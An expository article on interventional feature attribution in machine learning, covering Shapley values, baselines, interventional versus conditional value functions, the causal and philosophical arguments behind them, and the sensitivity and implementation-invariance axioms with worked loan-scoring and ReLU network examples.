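# Interventional feature attribution and the sensitivity axiom

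## How a prediction is divided among input features

Interventional feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining individual predictions of machine learning models. These methods work by changing a model's input values, recording how the output changes, and dividing that change among the inputs. Each input gets a number for its contribution to the prediction. Many of the methods divide the change using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint profit. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Shapley values are the de facto standard for tabular data, which is data arranged in rows and columns.

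People want such lists because most modern models are hard to interpret. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that anyone can understand a simple linear formula from its coefficients, but large collections of decision trees and deep neural networks perform too many operations to be understood this way. The law sometimes requires an explanation too. For example, a US lender that turns down an applicant must disclose the principal reasons, whatever model produced the score.

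Attribution is one kind of explanation, which divides the output the model actually gave among the input features. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes another kind, the counterfactual explanation, which gives a changed input, usually with the smallest change possible, for which the model would have decided differently. Mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates from input attribution, is the study of the parts inside a network and what they compute, while attribution needs only the inputs and the output.

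### The model and its target

For the purposes of attribution a trained model is a function $f$. It takes a list of $d$ values, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns a number $f(x)$. Each entry in the list is a feature: an applicant's income, a patient's blood pressure, the brightness of one pixel. (Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use the same word for a meaningful piece of information encoded in a network's internal activity, an ambiguity that *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) tries to clear up. In attribution a feature is always an input.)

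The target is the real-world quantity that the developers trained $f$ to predict. For a lender, it might be whether an applicant will repay. The model's output is a score, which may track repayment well or badly. To avoid confusing the two, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use one symbol for a person's true feature and another for the value plugged into the algorithm. They state that the output is a property of the computer system, not of the outside world. Because an attribution divides up the output, an applicant's income can have a large attribution in a model whose scores have little to do with who repays.

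### Baselines and absent features

In a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, feature $i$ adds $\beta_i x_i$ to the prediction, but using this term as the feature's contribution makes the answer depend on how the feature is coded. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. For a man, gender contributes nothing if men are coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1 and the coefficients are changed to match, even though every prediction stays the same. The contribution changes because $\beta_i x_i$ implicitly compares each value with zero, which means "male" in the first coding and "female" in the second.

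So the question needs a baseline, a reference input to compare with the input being explained. Janzing and colleagues point out that the question makes sense only after one has specified what the input should be instead. Given a baseline $x'$, the quantity to divide is the difference $f(x) - f(x')$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices of baseline: all zeros, the population average, a case drawn from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image.

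It also needs a rule for treating a feature as absent. Finding out what income adds means comparing the model's output with and without it. However, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that the model requires a value for every feature, so some value has to be supplied for the absent one. Retraining the model without the income column does not help much, because that produces a second model, and Chen and colleagues find it unsatisfying to explain the first model by the second's behaviour.

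The value function settles the matter. It assigns to every set $S$ of features a number $v(S)$, which is what the model's output counts as when only the features in $S$ are known. The simplest version fills the gaps from the baseline:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

Here $x_S$ contains the values of the features in $S$, taken from the input being explained, and $x'_{\bar S}$ contains the values of the other features, taken from the baseline. The value of $v$ is the output at the baseline when no features are known and the actual prediction when all of them are.

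### The Shapley value

Suppose a firm knows what profit it would make with any subset of its staff at work. How much of the total is due to one employee? Her effect on profit may depend on who else has turned up. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved this problem in a 1951 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gave a short recipe for the solution. Let the players join in a random order, with all orders equally likely. A player's value is the amount by which she raises the total at the moment she joins, averaged over the orders. For attribution, the features are the players and $v(S)$ is the profit:

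$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and the sum runs over every set $S$ of features that excludes $i$. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds when it joins $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $d!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, because the features before $i$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and those after it in $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways. In any single order, the features' additions take the total from $v(\varnothing)$ to $v(N)$, so their averages over all orders also add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Shapley proved that no other rule meets a short list of conditions, or axioms, and that proof accounts for much of the method's appeal.

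Averaging over orders matters when features interact. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a toy model for a moving company that outputs 1 ("hire") for men who are good lifters and 0 for everyone else. When an applicant who is both male and a good lifter is compared with a baseline who is neither, the feature added second gets all the credit, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives each feature one half.

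Computing the values exactly can take too long, because a model with $d$ features has $2^d$ sets $S$, which game theorists call coalitions. One health dataset that Chen and colleagues use has 79 features, which gives about $6 \times 10^{23}$ coalitions. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample of coalitions or orders, or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model. Exact values take little computation for decision trees and linear models.

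### A refused loan

A small example shows the whole calculation. A lender computes a score of 2 × income + savings, in some convenient unit, and lends to anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant with income 3 and savings 2 scores 8, and the lender refuses. Across all applicants the average income is 5 and the average savings are 1, which gives a score of 11. Let those averages be the baseline. Two features make four coalitions:

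| Known features | Income used | Savings used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| income only | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| savings only | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| both | 3 | 2 | 8 |

If income joins first, the value falls from 11 to 7, a change of −4, and savings then raise it to 8, a change of +1. If savings join first, they raise the value from 11 to 12, and income then lowers it to 8, so each feature's change is the same as before. The order doesn't matter because the score is a plain sum, in which neither feature alters the effect of the other. The attributions are therefore −4 for income and +1 for savings, which add up to −3, the applicant's score of 8 minus the average of 11.

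Chen and colleagues give a shortcut for linear models, in which each feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. The attributions are 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 for income and 1 × (2 − 1) = +1 for savings.

This calculation doesn't use the pass mark of 10. The attributions add up to the 3-point difference between this applicant and the average one, though the applicant missed the loan by only 2 points. One could instead divide the decision, counting a loan as 1 and a refusal as 0. The four values would then be 1, 0, 1 and 0, so income would get −1 and savings would get 0. Anyone computing an attribution has to choose both which output to explain and what to compare it with.

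### Which applicants to compare with

Someone refused a loan may care more about how they compare with people who got one than with the average applicant. Suppose that applicants who only just pass have an average income of 4 and average savings of 2, for a score of 10. Against that baseline, income gets −2 and savings get 0. Savings no longer count in the applicant's favour, as they did with the previous baseline, even though the applicant and the formula are the same.

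US lenders face this choice when they explain why they refused credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on US credit rules, allows a lender to pick its reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average. The average can be taken over all applicants or over those at or slightly above the pass mark. For an additive score like the one above, the shortfall on each factor is its Shapley attribution, so the comment permits two baselines that can produce different reasons. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) applies Shapley values to the same task, with passing applicants as references. Shapley's rule does not determine whether those references should be a broad group of near-passers or the ones who most resemble the applicant.

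Merrick and Taly measured the effect on a model that estimated the risk of default, trained on data from the online lending company Lending Club. The model gave one high-income borrower a score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. When they compared this application with all applications, whose average score was 0.14, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00, and recently opened accounts had 0.10. When they compared it with accepted applications only, whose average was 0.05, recent accounts had 0.11, credit score and income had 0.02 each, and the debt ratio had 0.03. These changes are small, but a borrower who saw only the comparison with all applications would conclude that three of the five features had played no part.

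Both comparisons use a group of references instead of a single baseline. This is common practice, partly because a single baseline is often odd. Chen and colleagues note, for example, that averaging a gender column gives a person who is half male and half female. With a group, the analyst takes a real case from the data, replaces its values for the features in $S$ with the applicant's, runs the model, repeats this for many cases and averages the outputs. This gives the same attributions as computing them against each case separately and then averaging.

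Averaging over references can, however, hide large effects that cancel. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals that Merrick and Taly studied, the hour of the day had a mean attribution of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals. Yet the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons with a single reference. It raised the prediction relative to some references and lowered it relative to others, so the effects cancelled in the mean. Small samples also add noise. With 100 references, the 95% confidence interval for the hour's attribution ran from −36 to 15.

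### Setting a feature and observing it

There are two ways to draw values from a group of cases to fill the gaps, and they differ in whether a value is set or observed. This distinction recurs throughout the debate about attribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates it with a barometer. Air pressure drives both the barometer's reading and the weather, so somebody who observes a low reading has reason to expect a storm. Somebody who turns the dial to "low" by hand has no such reason, because doing so cuts the dial's link with the pressure.

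An interventional value function sets. It fixes the features in $S$ and draws the others from their ordinary distribution, ignoring the fixed values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over those draws. The function is also called the marginal value function, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes it as the most common choice. The absent features' values all come from the same case, which preserves any links among them but breaks their links with the fixed features.

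A conditional value function, which some authors call observational, draws the absent features from cases that share the known values: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. Sarpong and Commey note that it agrees with the interventional value function only when the features are statistically independent, which they seldom are in real data.

In the loan example, an analyst who sets income to 3 does so for every applicant on file and leaves their savings unchanged. Average savings remain 1, the value of "income only" is 7, and the attributions are −4 and +1 as before. An analyst who observes an income of 3 looks only at applicants who earn that much. If they save less than others (0.5 on average), and applicants with savings of 2 earn more than others (5.5 on average), the value of "income only" is 6.5 and that of "savings only" is 13. Income now gets −4.75 and savings get +1.75. The sum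 is still −3, but each attribution now partly reflects the statistical dependence between the two features.

Observing a value is also harder than setting one, because a dataset may hold few cases, or none, that match the applicant on several features at once, while an analyst can set a value by typing it in. Chen and colleagues stress that the intervention changes only the values inside the computer. Nobody's income changes, and the analyst need not know how a change in income would affect a person's savings. Janzing and colleagues base their defence of the interventional version on this point, because a program's inputs cause its output regardless of how the quantities they represent are related in the world.

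## The argument that varying the inputs shows how a model works

The defence of interventional attribution assumes that a program's inputs cause its output, and that you find out what a cause does by changing it and observing the effect. If both are true, setting a model's inputs to different values and recording the output shows what the output depends on. Critics have questioned whether a model has causes at all, and even people who accept the argument disagree about how much varying the inputs reveals about how a model works.

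### Quantitative input influence

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, gave an early version of the argument. They wanted to measure how much each input influences a system's decisions when an auditor can run the system on any input but cannot see its internal workings. Their example is again a moving company, whose classifier (a model that sorts applicants into "hire" and "reject") has gender and lifting ability among its inputs. Men can lift more on average, so both inputs correlate with being hired, and an auditor can't tell from a record of past decisions which of them the classifier uses. The distinction matters for deciding whether the company is discriminating, because a company that selects on lifting ability may be able to plead business necessity.

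An analyst can test whether an input influences a classifier by changing that input. Suppose a hiring classifier approves 20% of the women. The analyst replaces every woman's gender entry with a random value, runs the classifier again and finds that the number approved stays the same. When she randomizes the women's lifting ability instead, the number approved goes up by 20%. Lifting ability therefore influences this classifier's results for women and gender does not, although the two are strongly correlated.

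The general definition starts from a quantity of interest $Q$, a number that describes some aspect of the system's behaviour, such as the share of women it approves. The influence of input $i$ is

$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i).$$

$X$ is a case from the data, and $X_{-i}U_i$ is the same case with input $i$ replaced by $U_i$, a value drawn from that input's ordinary distribution independently of the case's other values. The random draw breaks the correlation between input $i$ and everything else, so any change in $Q$ comes from input $i$ alone. In the example, lifting ability has a negative influence because the women's approval rate is lower with their own scores than it would be with random ones.

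$Q$ can also be one person's outcome or the gap between two groups. Datta and colleagues studied a classifier that predicted income from US census data and found that marital status, not sex, had the greatest influence on the gap between men and women.

Changing one input at a time can miss the inputs' influence altogether. If a classifier approves only people who are old and have high incomes, no single change reverses the result for someone young with a low income. Datta and colleagues examined 19,537 people in the census data and found that, for more than half of them, no single input had any influence on the outcome. They therefore randomise whole sets of inputs, measure how much input $i$ adds when it joins a set, and average these additions with the Shapley value.

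For an individual's outcome, the attributions are the same as with the interventional value function $v$. Randomising income while holding savings fixed is the same experiment as computing $v$ with savings fixed and income drawn from the data. The influence of a set $S$ is therefore $v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$. Reversing every order in which the features join turns one calculation into the other.

To compare their measure with correlations, Datta and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers, one with gender among its inputs and one without. They used the census data and a survey of young Americans, and the classifiers trained on the survey predicted arrests. For a simple linear classifier on the census data, the correlation between gender and the prediction was 0.218 with gender as an input and 0.215 without. For another classifier, on the arrests data, the correlation rose from 0.247 to 0.260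 when they removed gender. The influence of gender ranged from 0.012 to 0.149 in the eight classifiers that had it as an input, and was zero in the eight that did not. The zeros follow from the definition, since randomising an input that a classifier doesn't use cannot change its predictions. The correlations barely distinguish classifiers that use gender from those that don't, which is the more informative result.

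Attributions of this kind can also correct a natural guess about why a classifier produced a result. One man in the census data, called Mr X, had capital gains of about \$14,000. Only 2.1% of people with gains above \$10,000 had low incomes, yet the classifier put him in the low-income group. The inputs that influenced this result most were his marital status, family relationship and education, rather than his ethnicity or country of origin, which he might have suspected.

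### A person's features and a program's inputs

Janzing and colleagues set out the causal reasoning behind this procedure, though they say that the work of Datta and colleagues already contains these ideas at least implicitly. The reasoning starts from the distinction between each true feature of the person, $\tilde X_j$, and the corresponding input to the program, $X_j$. In ordinary use the two are equal, but they can differ. A clerk who types 3 instead of 5 changes the income the program receives, and so the score, without changing what the applicant earns or has saved.

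Janzing and colleagues then draw a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each true feature has an arrow to its own input, and each input has an arrow to the output $Y$. The true features may influence one another or share common causes, which is why the inputs are correlated.

Suppose an analyst sets the inputs in some set $T$ to the values $x_T$. This removes the arrows into those inputs, because their values now come from the analyst instead of the person. Everything else in the diagram stays the same. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation $do(X_T = x_T)$ to distinguish such an intervention from observing that $X_T = x_T$.

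The expected output after the intervention follows in a few steps. The output is always $Y = f(X_T, X_{\bar T})$, where $\bar T$ stands for the inputs outside $T$. Once the analyst has set the inputs in $T$, this becomes $Y = f(x_T, X_{\bar T})$. The other inputs still copy the true features, which the intervention has not touched, so they keep their ordinary joint distribution $p(x_{\bar T})$. Averaging over that distribution gives

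$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \int f(x_T, x_{\bar T})\, p(x_{\bar T})\, dx_{\bar T} = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})].$$

The right-hand side is the interventional value function with $T$ in place of $S$, so it gives the expected output after setting the inputs in $T$.

Observation would instead require the distribution $p(x_{\bar T} \mid x_T)$ and give the conditional value function. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) repeats the derivation and reaches the same result.

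The calculation does not use the causal arrows among the true features, so the only causal knowledge it requires is that the inputs cause the output. The causal order in the world may even be the reverse of the order in the program. For example, a disease causes symptoms, but a diagnostic program receives the symptoms and outputs the disease.

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) similarly concludes that freely choosing a model's input counts as an intervention and requires no specific causal knowledge. It also argues that causal language clarifies the study of a model but adds nothing formally new. An analyst can run the program, whereas scientists need causal models to predict the results of experiments they cannot carry out.

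The derivation shows which average corresponds to setting inputs, but it doesn't determine which baseline to use. For instance, to explain why a system treated one person differently from another, Datta and colleagues suggest replacing the first person's inputs with the second person's instead of with random values.

### Changing an input and changing the world

An attribution based on interventions is easy to misread as a forecast. The lender's score is 2 × income + savings. Suppose that people save half of any extra income. Raising only the income input by one unit raises an applicant's score by 2, and this is the effect that the interventional calculation measures. A real pay rise of one unit raises the score by 2.5, because savings go up too. Predicting that larger increase requires knowing how income affects savings, which can't be learned by running the program.

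Some methods take into account how the features affect one another. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) represents these causal relations as a graph and requires each feature's attribution to cover both its direct effect on the output and its effect through other features. Income would then get some of the credit that would otherwise go to savings. This suits a user who wants to know how a person's circumstances led to a score. However, somebody has to supply the graph, and the quality of the attributions depends on its accuracy.

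Sarpong and Commey are more sceptical of attribution in general. They argue that most methods, including all gradient-based ones, compute associations relative to some reference distribution. In their view, these associations become causal only under assumptions about how the data were generated, and authors rarely state these assumptions, which hold even less often. They define a causal effect as the change in the prediction under an outside intervention on a feature.

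Whether they are right depends on what the intervention changes. If it changes the person's income, the pay-rise example supports them, because the answer depends on how people save. If it changes the number in the program, the derivation by Janzing and colleagues holds without any assumption about how the data arose. The warning still matters for anyone who treats an attribution as advice. An applicant whose income has an attribution of −4 cannot conclude that an average income would add exactly 4 points to the score, since a person who earned more would probably differ in other ways.

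### Explanations as answers to what-if questions

Even if the calculation is causal, one may ask why the effects of hypothetical changes should explain an actual prediction. Supporters can draw on the philosopher James Woodward, who argues that an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) applies this account to AI.

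On Woodward's definition, an explanation of why a variable $Y$ has the value $y$ needs a generalisation that relates changes in another variable $X$ to changes in $Y$. The generalisation must be at least approximately true. It must give $y$ for the actual value of $X$, and the correct, different value of $Y$ for at least one other value that an intervention could give $X$. Buijsman's example is a window broken by a baseball. A good explanation is that glass breaks when an object hits it above a certain speed, and that the ball was travelling faster than that. This covers the actual throw and slower throws that would have left the window intact.

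Buijsman asks for a rule that reproduces a black-box program's output, within a chosen margin of error, for both the actual input and at least one input with a different output. The causes in such a rule are the program's inputs, even when causation runs the other way in the world. For example, a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but in a program that calculates heights from shadows, the length of the shadow explains the height that the program reports.

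Buijsman notes that David Watson and Luciano Floridi use the same definition in a formal account of how to explain individual predictions. They observe that SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley attributions, often takes the model's average output as its implicit point of comparison. On Woodward's account this is a limitation, because every why-question has a contrast and the average may be the wrong contrast.

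However, Buijsman concludes that pointing to the importance of features is only a first step towards an explanation, because it doesn't show how the features determine the output. The refused applicant's attributions of −4 for income and +1 for savings illustrate the problem. A reader who knows that the score is linear and that the applicant's income is 2 below average can divide −4 by −2 to recover the coefficient of 2, and use it to answer further what-if questions. Without knowing that the score is linear, a reader can't do this, because the same −4 could come from a steady slope or from a sudden drop somewhere between an income of 5 and an income of 3. The individual runs of the model would distinguish these cases, since each one answers a what-if question, but the attribution reduces them to one number per feature.

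### Whether a mathematical function has causes

One objection is to the premise that inputs cause outputs. A trained model is a mathematical function, and functions don't cause anything. The numbers 2 and 2, for example, don't cause 4. Buijsman (2026) makes this objection in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*. A model is software, which he regards as an abstract specification that many different machines can carry out. The chips in a particular computer do go through causal processes, but someone who asks why a model gave a certain output isn't asking about those. The answer would be the same on another machine that worked properly.

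Buijsman nevertheless keeps almost all of the what-if account. The output still depends on the input, because a different input could have led to a different output, and one can check this by running the program. He also restates Woodward's conditions for a proper intervention without the word "cause". The intervention must change the input, cut the input off from whatever normally determines it, affect the output only through the input, and be independent of everything else that affects the output. An analyst who edits one value and leaves the rest alone meets all four conditions.

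The direction of explanation is harder to account for. We explain outputs by inputs and never the reverse, but an equation can be read in both directions. Some algorithms start from a desired output and calculate the nearest input that would produce it, so the input can seem to depend on the output just as definitely. Buijsman explains the direction by the order of execution. On any machine, the program needs the input before it can compute the output, and overwriting the output afterwards doesn't change the input.

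Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take the opposite view, that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. They point out that programmers already reason about causes and effects among a program's variables when they debug. In their view, a computational model is more than a mathematical function from inputs to outputs, because it has variables that one can intervene on.

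For feature attribution, it makes little difference who is right, because both sides would run the same experiments and accept the same results, and Buijsman's solution to the problem of direction itself relies on the order of events in real machines. Someone persuaded by the objection can replace "the inputs cause the output" with "the output depends on the inputs", and the rest of the argument still holds.

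### Dependence and mechanism

In a thin sense, knowing what the output depends on amounts to knowing how the model works. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe a causal mechanism as a function that transforms some variables (the causes) into others (the effects). The whole model is a mechanism in this sense, and varying its inputs is a way to find out how its output depends on them.

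Researchers who study the insides of networks usually mean more than this by "how a model works". Saphra and Wiegreffe's strictest definition of mechanistic interpretability requires causal claims about the stages between input and output, and it excludes tests that use only inputs and outputs. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term to distinguish the study of circuits inside a network from saliency methods, which are attribution methods that highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier.

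Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, uses a fuller notion of mechanism that comes from the philosophy of biology and neuroscience. A mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that they produce the behaviour. Explaining a system means breaking it into parts and working out what each does. One of his examples is a study in which OpenAI researchers traced how an image network detects curves. They found that units responding to simple lines feed into units responding to curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to copy this arrangement, and the copy responded much as the original did. Rabiza accepts that a mathematical description of a network omits the physical detail that strict mechanists ask for, and calls such a description a mechanism sketch. Even a sketch identifies parts, unlike a list of input attributions.

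Two small circuits make the difference concrete. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. One gate checks whether the first two inputs match, another checks whether the last two match, and a final gate checks whether those two results agree. They also describe a second arrangement, in which one gate checks whether the first two inputs match, another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies that answer. Geiger and colleagues use the pair to show that one can carve up the same system into different variables. Built as two separate devices, the circuits would give the same output for all sixteen possible inputs. (In both, the output is 1 exactly when the number of 1s is even.)

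Flipping the result of the gate that compares the first two inputs reverses the output of the first device and has no effect on that of the second. But no experiment on the inputs can tell the two devices apart, so attributions computed from inputs and outputs are identical. If all sixteen input combinations are equally likely and the device outputs 1, the Shapley value gives each input 1/8, because the average output stays at one half until the last of the four inputs is known. This attribution is correct for both devices, but it does not show that either of them compares inputs in pairs. The next section covers implementation invariance, which formally requires such agreement.

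### The conclusions that an intervention supports

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use Pearl's ladder of causal questions to match conclusions to evidence. The ladder runs from observing, to intervening, to asking what would have happened in a particular case, and evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one.

The running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. A pattern of internal activity may predict refusal even if the model doesn't use that pattern. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the intervention works under the conditions tested. But this doesn't show that the activity is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

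Joshi and colleagues are mainly concerned with activity inside language models, but they count the input as layer zero of the network, and the same reasoning carries over to the loan model:

| Question | What the answer supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Do applicants with low incomes get refused more often? | Income predicts refusal | Whether the model reads income at all |
| Does setting the income input change the scores? | Scores depend on the income input, for the values tried | How the program combines income with savings, and what happens at other values |
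| Would this applicant have passed with an income of 5 typed in? | Yes: the score would have been 12, and the pass mark is 10 | Whether the same change would be enough for other applicants |

The last row is easier to fill in for a loan model than for the inside of a language model. If the loan model always gives the same output for the same input, an analyst can change one value for an applicant, run the model again, and see how the output changes. Joshi and colleagues think that claims about what a language model would have done under an internal change nobody has made remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

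Interventions on the inputs can never single out one account of how a model works internally. Joshi and colleagues call the hypotheses that a given set of interactions cannot distinguish an equivalence class. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same until somebody brings a magnet near. For someone who can only change inputs and read outputs, all programs that compute the same function belong to one class. In practice the class is larger, because an analyst tries a limited number of inputs, and two models can agree on all of those but differ on others.

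## What the sensitivity axiom requires

Attribution methods turn a model's outputs into one number per feature, called the feature's attribution. Different methods often give different numbers for the same prediction, and there are no known correct numbers to check them against. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) therefore proposed axioms, which are properties that every attribution method should have, and rejected methods that lack them. Two of these axioms, Sensitivity(a) and Sensitivity(b), tie a feature's attribution to its influence on the output.

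### Why tests on data were not enough

To test attribution methods on images, researchers have randomly changed the brightness of the pixels with the largest attributions and measured how far the model's score drops. A large drop is supposed to mean that the method found the pixels that matter. But the altered image looks unnatural, and the score may drop only because the network never saw anything like it in training. Researchers have also measured how much of the attribution falls inside a box that people drew around the object. This test penalises a method for correctly attributing part of the score to the background when the model uses it. Sundararajan and colleagues, for example, found that some pixels on the leaf in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly received attribution too.

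If the leaf gets credit, the model may have learned to rely on leaves, or the attribution method may be faulty. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could think of no test that separates a faulty model from a faulty method, or either from the side effects of altering the data. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, still call testing a significant challenge. An axiom avoids this problem because it concerns the method alone. Without using any data, one can prove that a method satisfies the axiom for every model or find a small model for which it doesn't.

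The axioms come from the economics of cost sharing, which studies how to divide the cost of a project among people who made different demands on it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) applied them to attribution before *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* did, and it already included the rule that a variable with no effect on the outcome gets zero attribution.

### The two parts of the axiom

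Let $\phi_i(x, x', f)$ be the attribution to feature $i$ when the input is $x$ and the baseline is $x'$. Sensitivity(a) covers comparisons in which only one feature changes. If the output changes as well, that feature must get some credit:

$$x_j = x'_j \text{ for all } j \neq i \ \text{ and } \ f(x) \neq f(x') \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi_i(x, x', f) \neq 0.$$

Sensitivity(b) covers features that the function never uses. If changing feature $i$ alone never changes the output, whatever the other values are, then

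$$\phi_i(x, x', f) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } x'.$$

The lender's score is 2 × income + savings. An applicant with income 3 and savings 2 scores 8, and one with income 5 and savings 2 scores 12. When the second applicant is the baseline for the first, Sensitivity(a) requires a non-zero attribution for income. If the lender's files also contain shoe sizes, which the formula doesn't use, Sensitivity(b) requires an attribution of zero for shoe size in every comparison.

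If a method satisfies Sensitivity(b) and gives shoe size any credit, an auditor can conclude that the model uses shoe size for at least some applicants. This inference fails for the conditional value function because it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, as a later section explains.

### Changes that gradients miss

A feature's gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly. In a linear model, the gradient equals the coefficient, so gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, seems like a natural way to extend coefficients to neural networks. It satisfies Sensitivity(b) because the gradient for an unused feature is zero everywhere. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the same fact to prove Sensitivity(b) for a newer gradient-based method.

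Sensitivity(a) is where gradients fail. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has one input and one ReLU, a standard building block that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

The output is $1 - 1 = 0$ at the baseline $x' = 0$ and $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 1$ at the input $x = 2$. It equals $x$ between 0 and 1 and stays constant after that, so the gradient at 2 is zero. Gradient × input therefore gives $x$ an attribution of 2 × 0 = 0, even though $x$ is the model's only feature and caused the whole change in output.

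Flat stretches are common in practice. A lender's yes-or-no decision changes only at the cutoff score, so its gradient is zero for almost every applicant. Sundararajan and colleagues say that this problem makes gradients in image networks concentrate on irrelevant features.

LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input, can fail in the same way. If it samples only values between 1.5 and 2.5 in the example above, every output is 1 and the fitted slope is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues note that nothing guarantees the sampled region will extend beyond the flat part.

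Deconvolution and guided back-propagation fail for a different reason. Both start from the output and send a signal backwards through the network to the inputs, and both block negative signals at each ReLU. Consider this network:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

With $x_1$ fixed at 3, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1, and the ordinary gradient for $x_2$ is −1. But because $x_2$ only lowers the output, the signal that reaches its ReLU is always negative. Both methods discard this signal and assign $x_2$ zero attribution for every input.

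### Two networks that compute the same function

DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also work backwards from the output, but they were designed to handle regions where the function is flat. DeepLift runs the network on both the input and the baseline and uses each unit's average slope between the two in place of its gradient. In the one-input example, the average slope from 0 to 2 is 1/2, so the feature gets 2 × 1/2 = 1, the full change in the output. LRP starts with the output score and distributes it back layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's contribution to the next layer.

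Sundararajan and colleagues object that these methods break another axiom, implementation invariance. It requires that if two networks give the same output for every input, their attributions are always the same. To show the failure, they compare the two-input network above with this one:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

The two networks differ only in where they subtract 1. This doesn't affect the output when $x_1$ is at least 1, and both networks output 0 when $x_1$ is below 1, so $f$ and $g$ are the same function.

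*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a formula for DeepLift that makes the difference easy to calculate. Let the input be (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The output of both networks goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

In $f$, the final ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 1/2. The first ReLU on each input has a slope of 1. The attributions are therefore 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 for $x_1$ and −1 × 1/2 = −0.5 for $x_2$.

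In $g$, the input and output of the final ReLU both go from 0 to 1, so its slope is 1. The input to the ReLU on $x_1$ now goes from −1 to 2 and its output goes from 0 to 2, so its slope is 2/3. The attributions are 3 × 2/3 = 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. Both pairs of attributions add up to 1, but they divide it differently between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

Gradients don't have this problem. By the chain rule, multiplying and adding the gradients of the individual steps gives the gradient of the whole function, however one divides the function into steps. Average slopes have no such rule in general. They multiply correctly along a chain in which each step has one input, because the intermediate differences cancel. The problem arises when a unit combines several inputs, as the final ReLU does here.

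Whether LRP passes this test depends on the version. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the version they tested also gives different attributions for $f$ and $g$. Ancona and colleagues prove that a common variant, ε-LRP, is identical to gradient × input in any network whose only non-linear units are ReLUs. That variant gives 3 and −1 for both networks, so it passes, but it also fails on flat stretches, as gradient × input does. Sarpong and Commey add that some of LRP's rules can give credit even to an unused feature.

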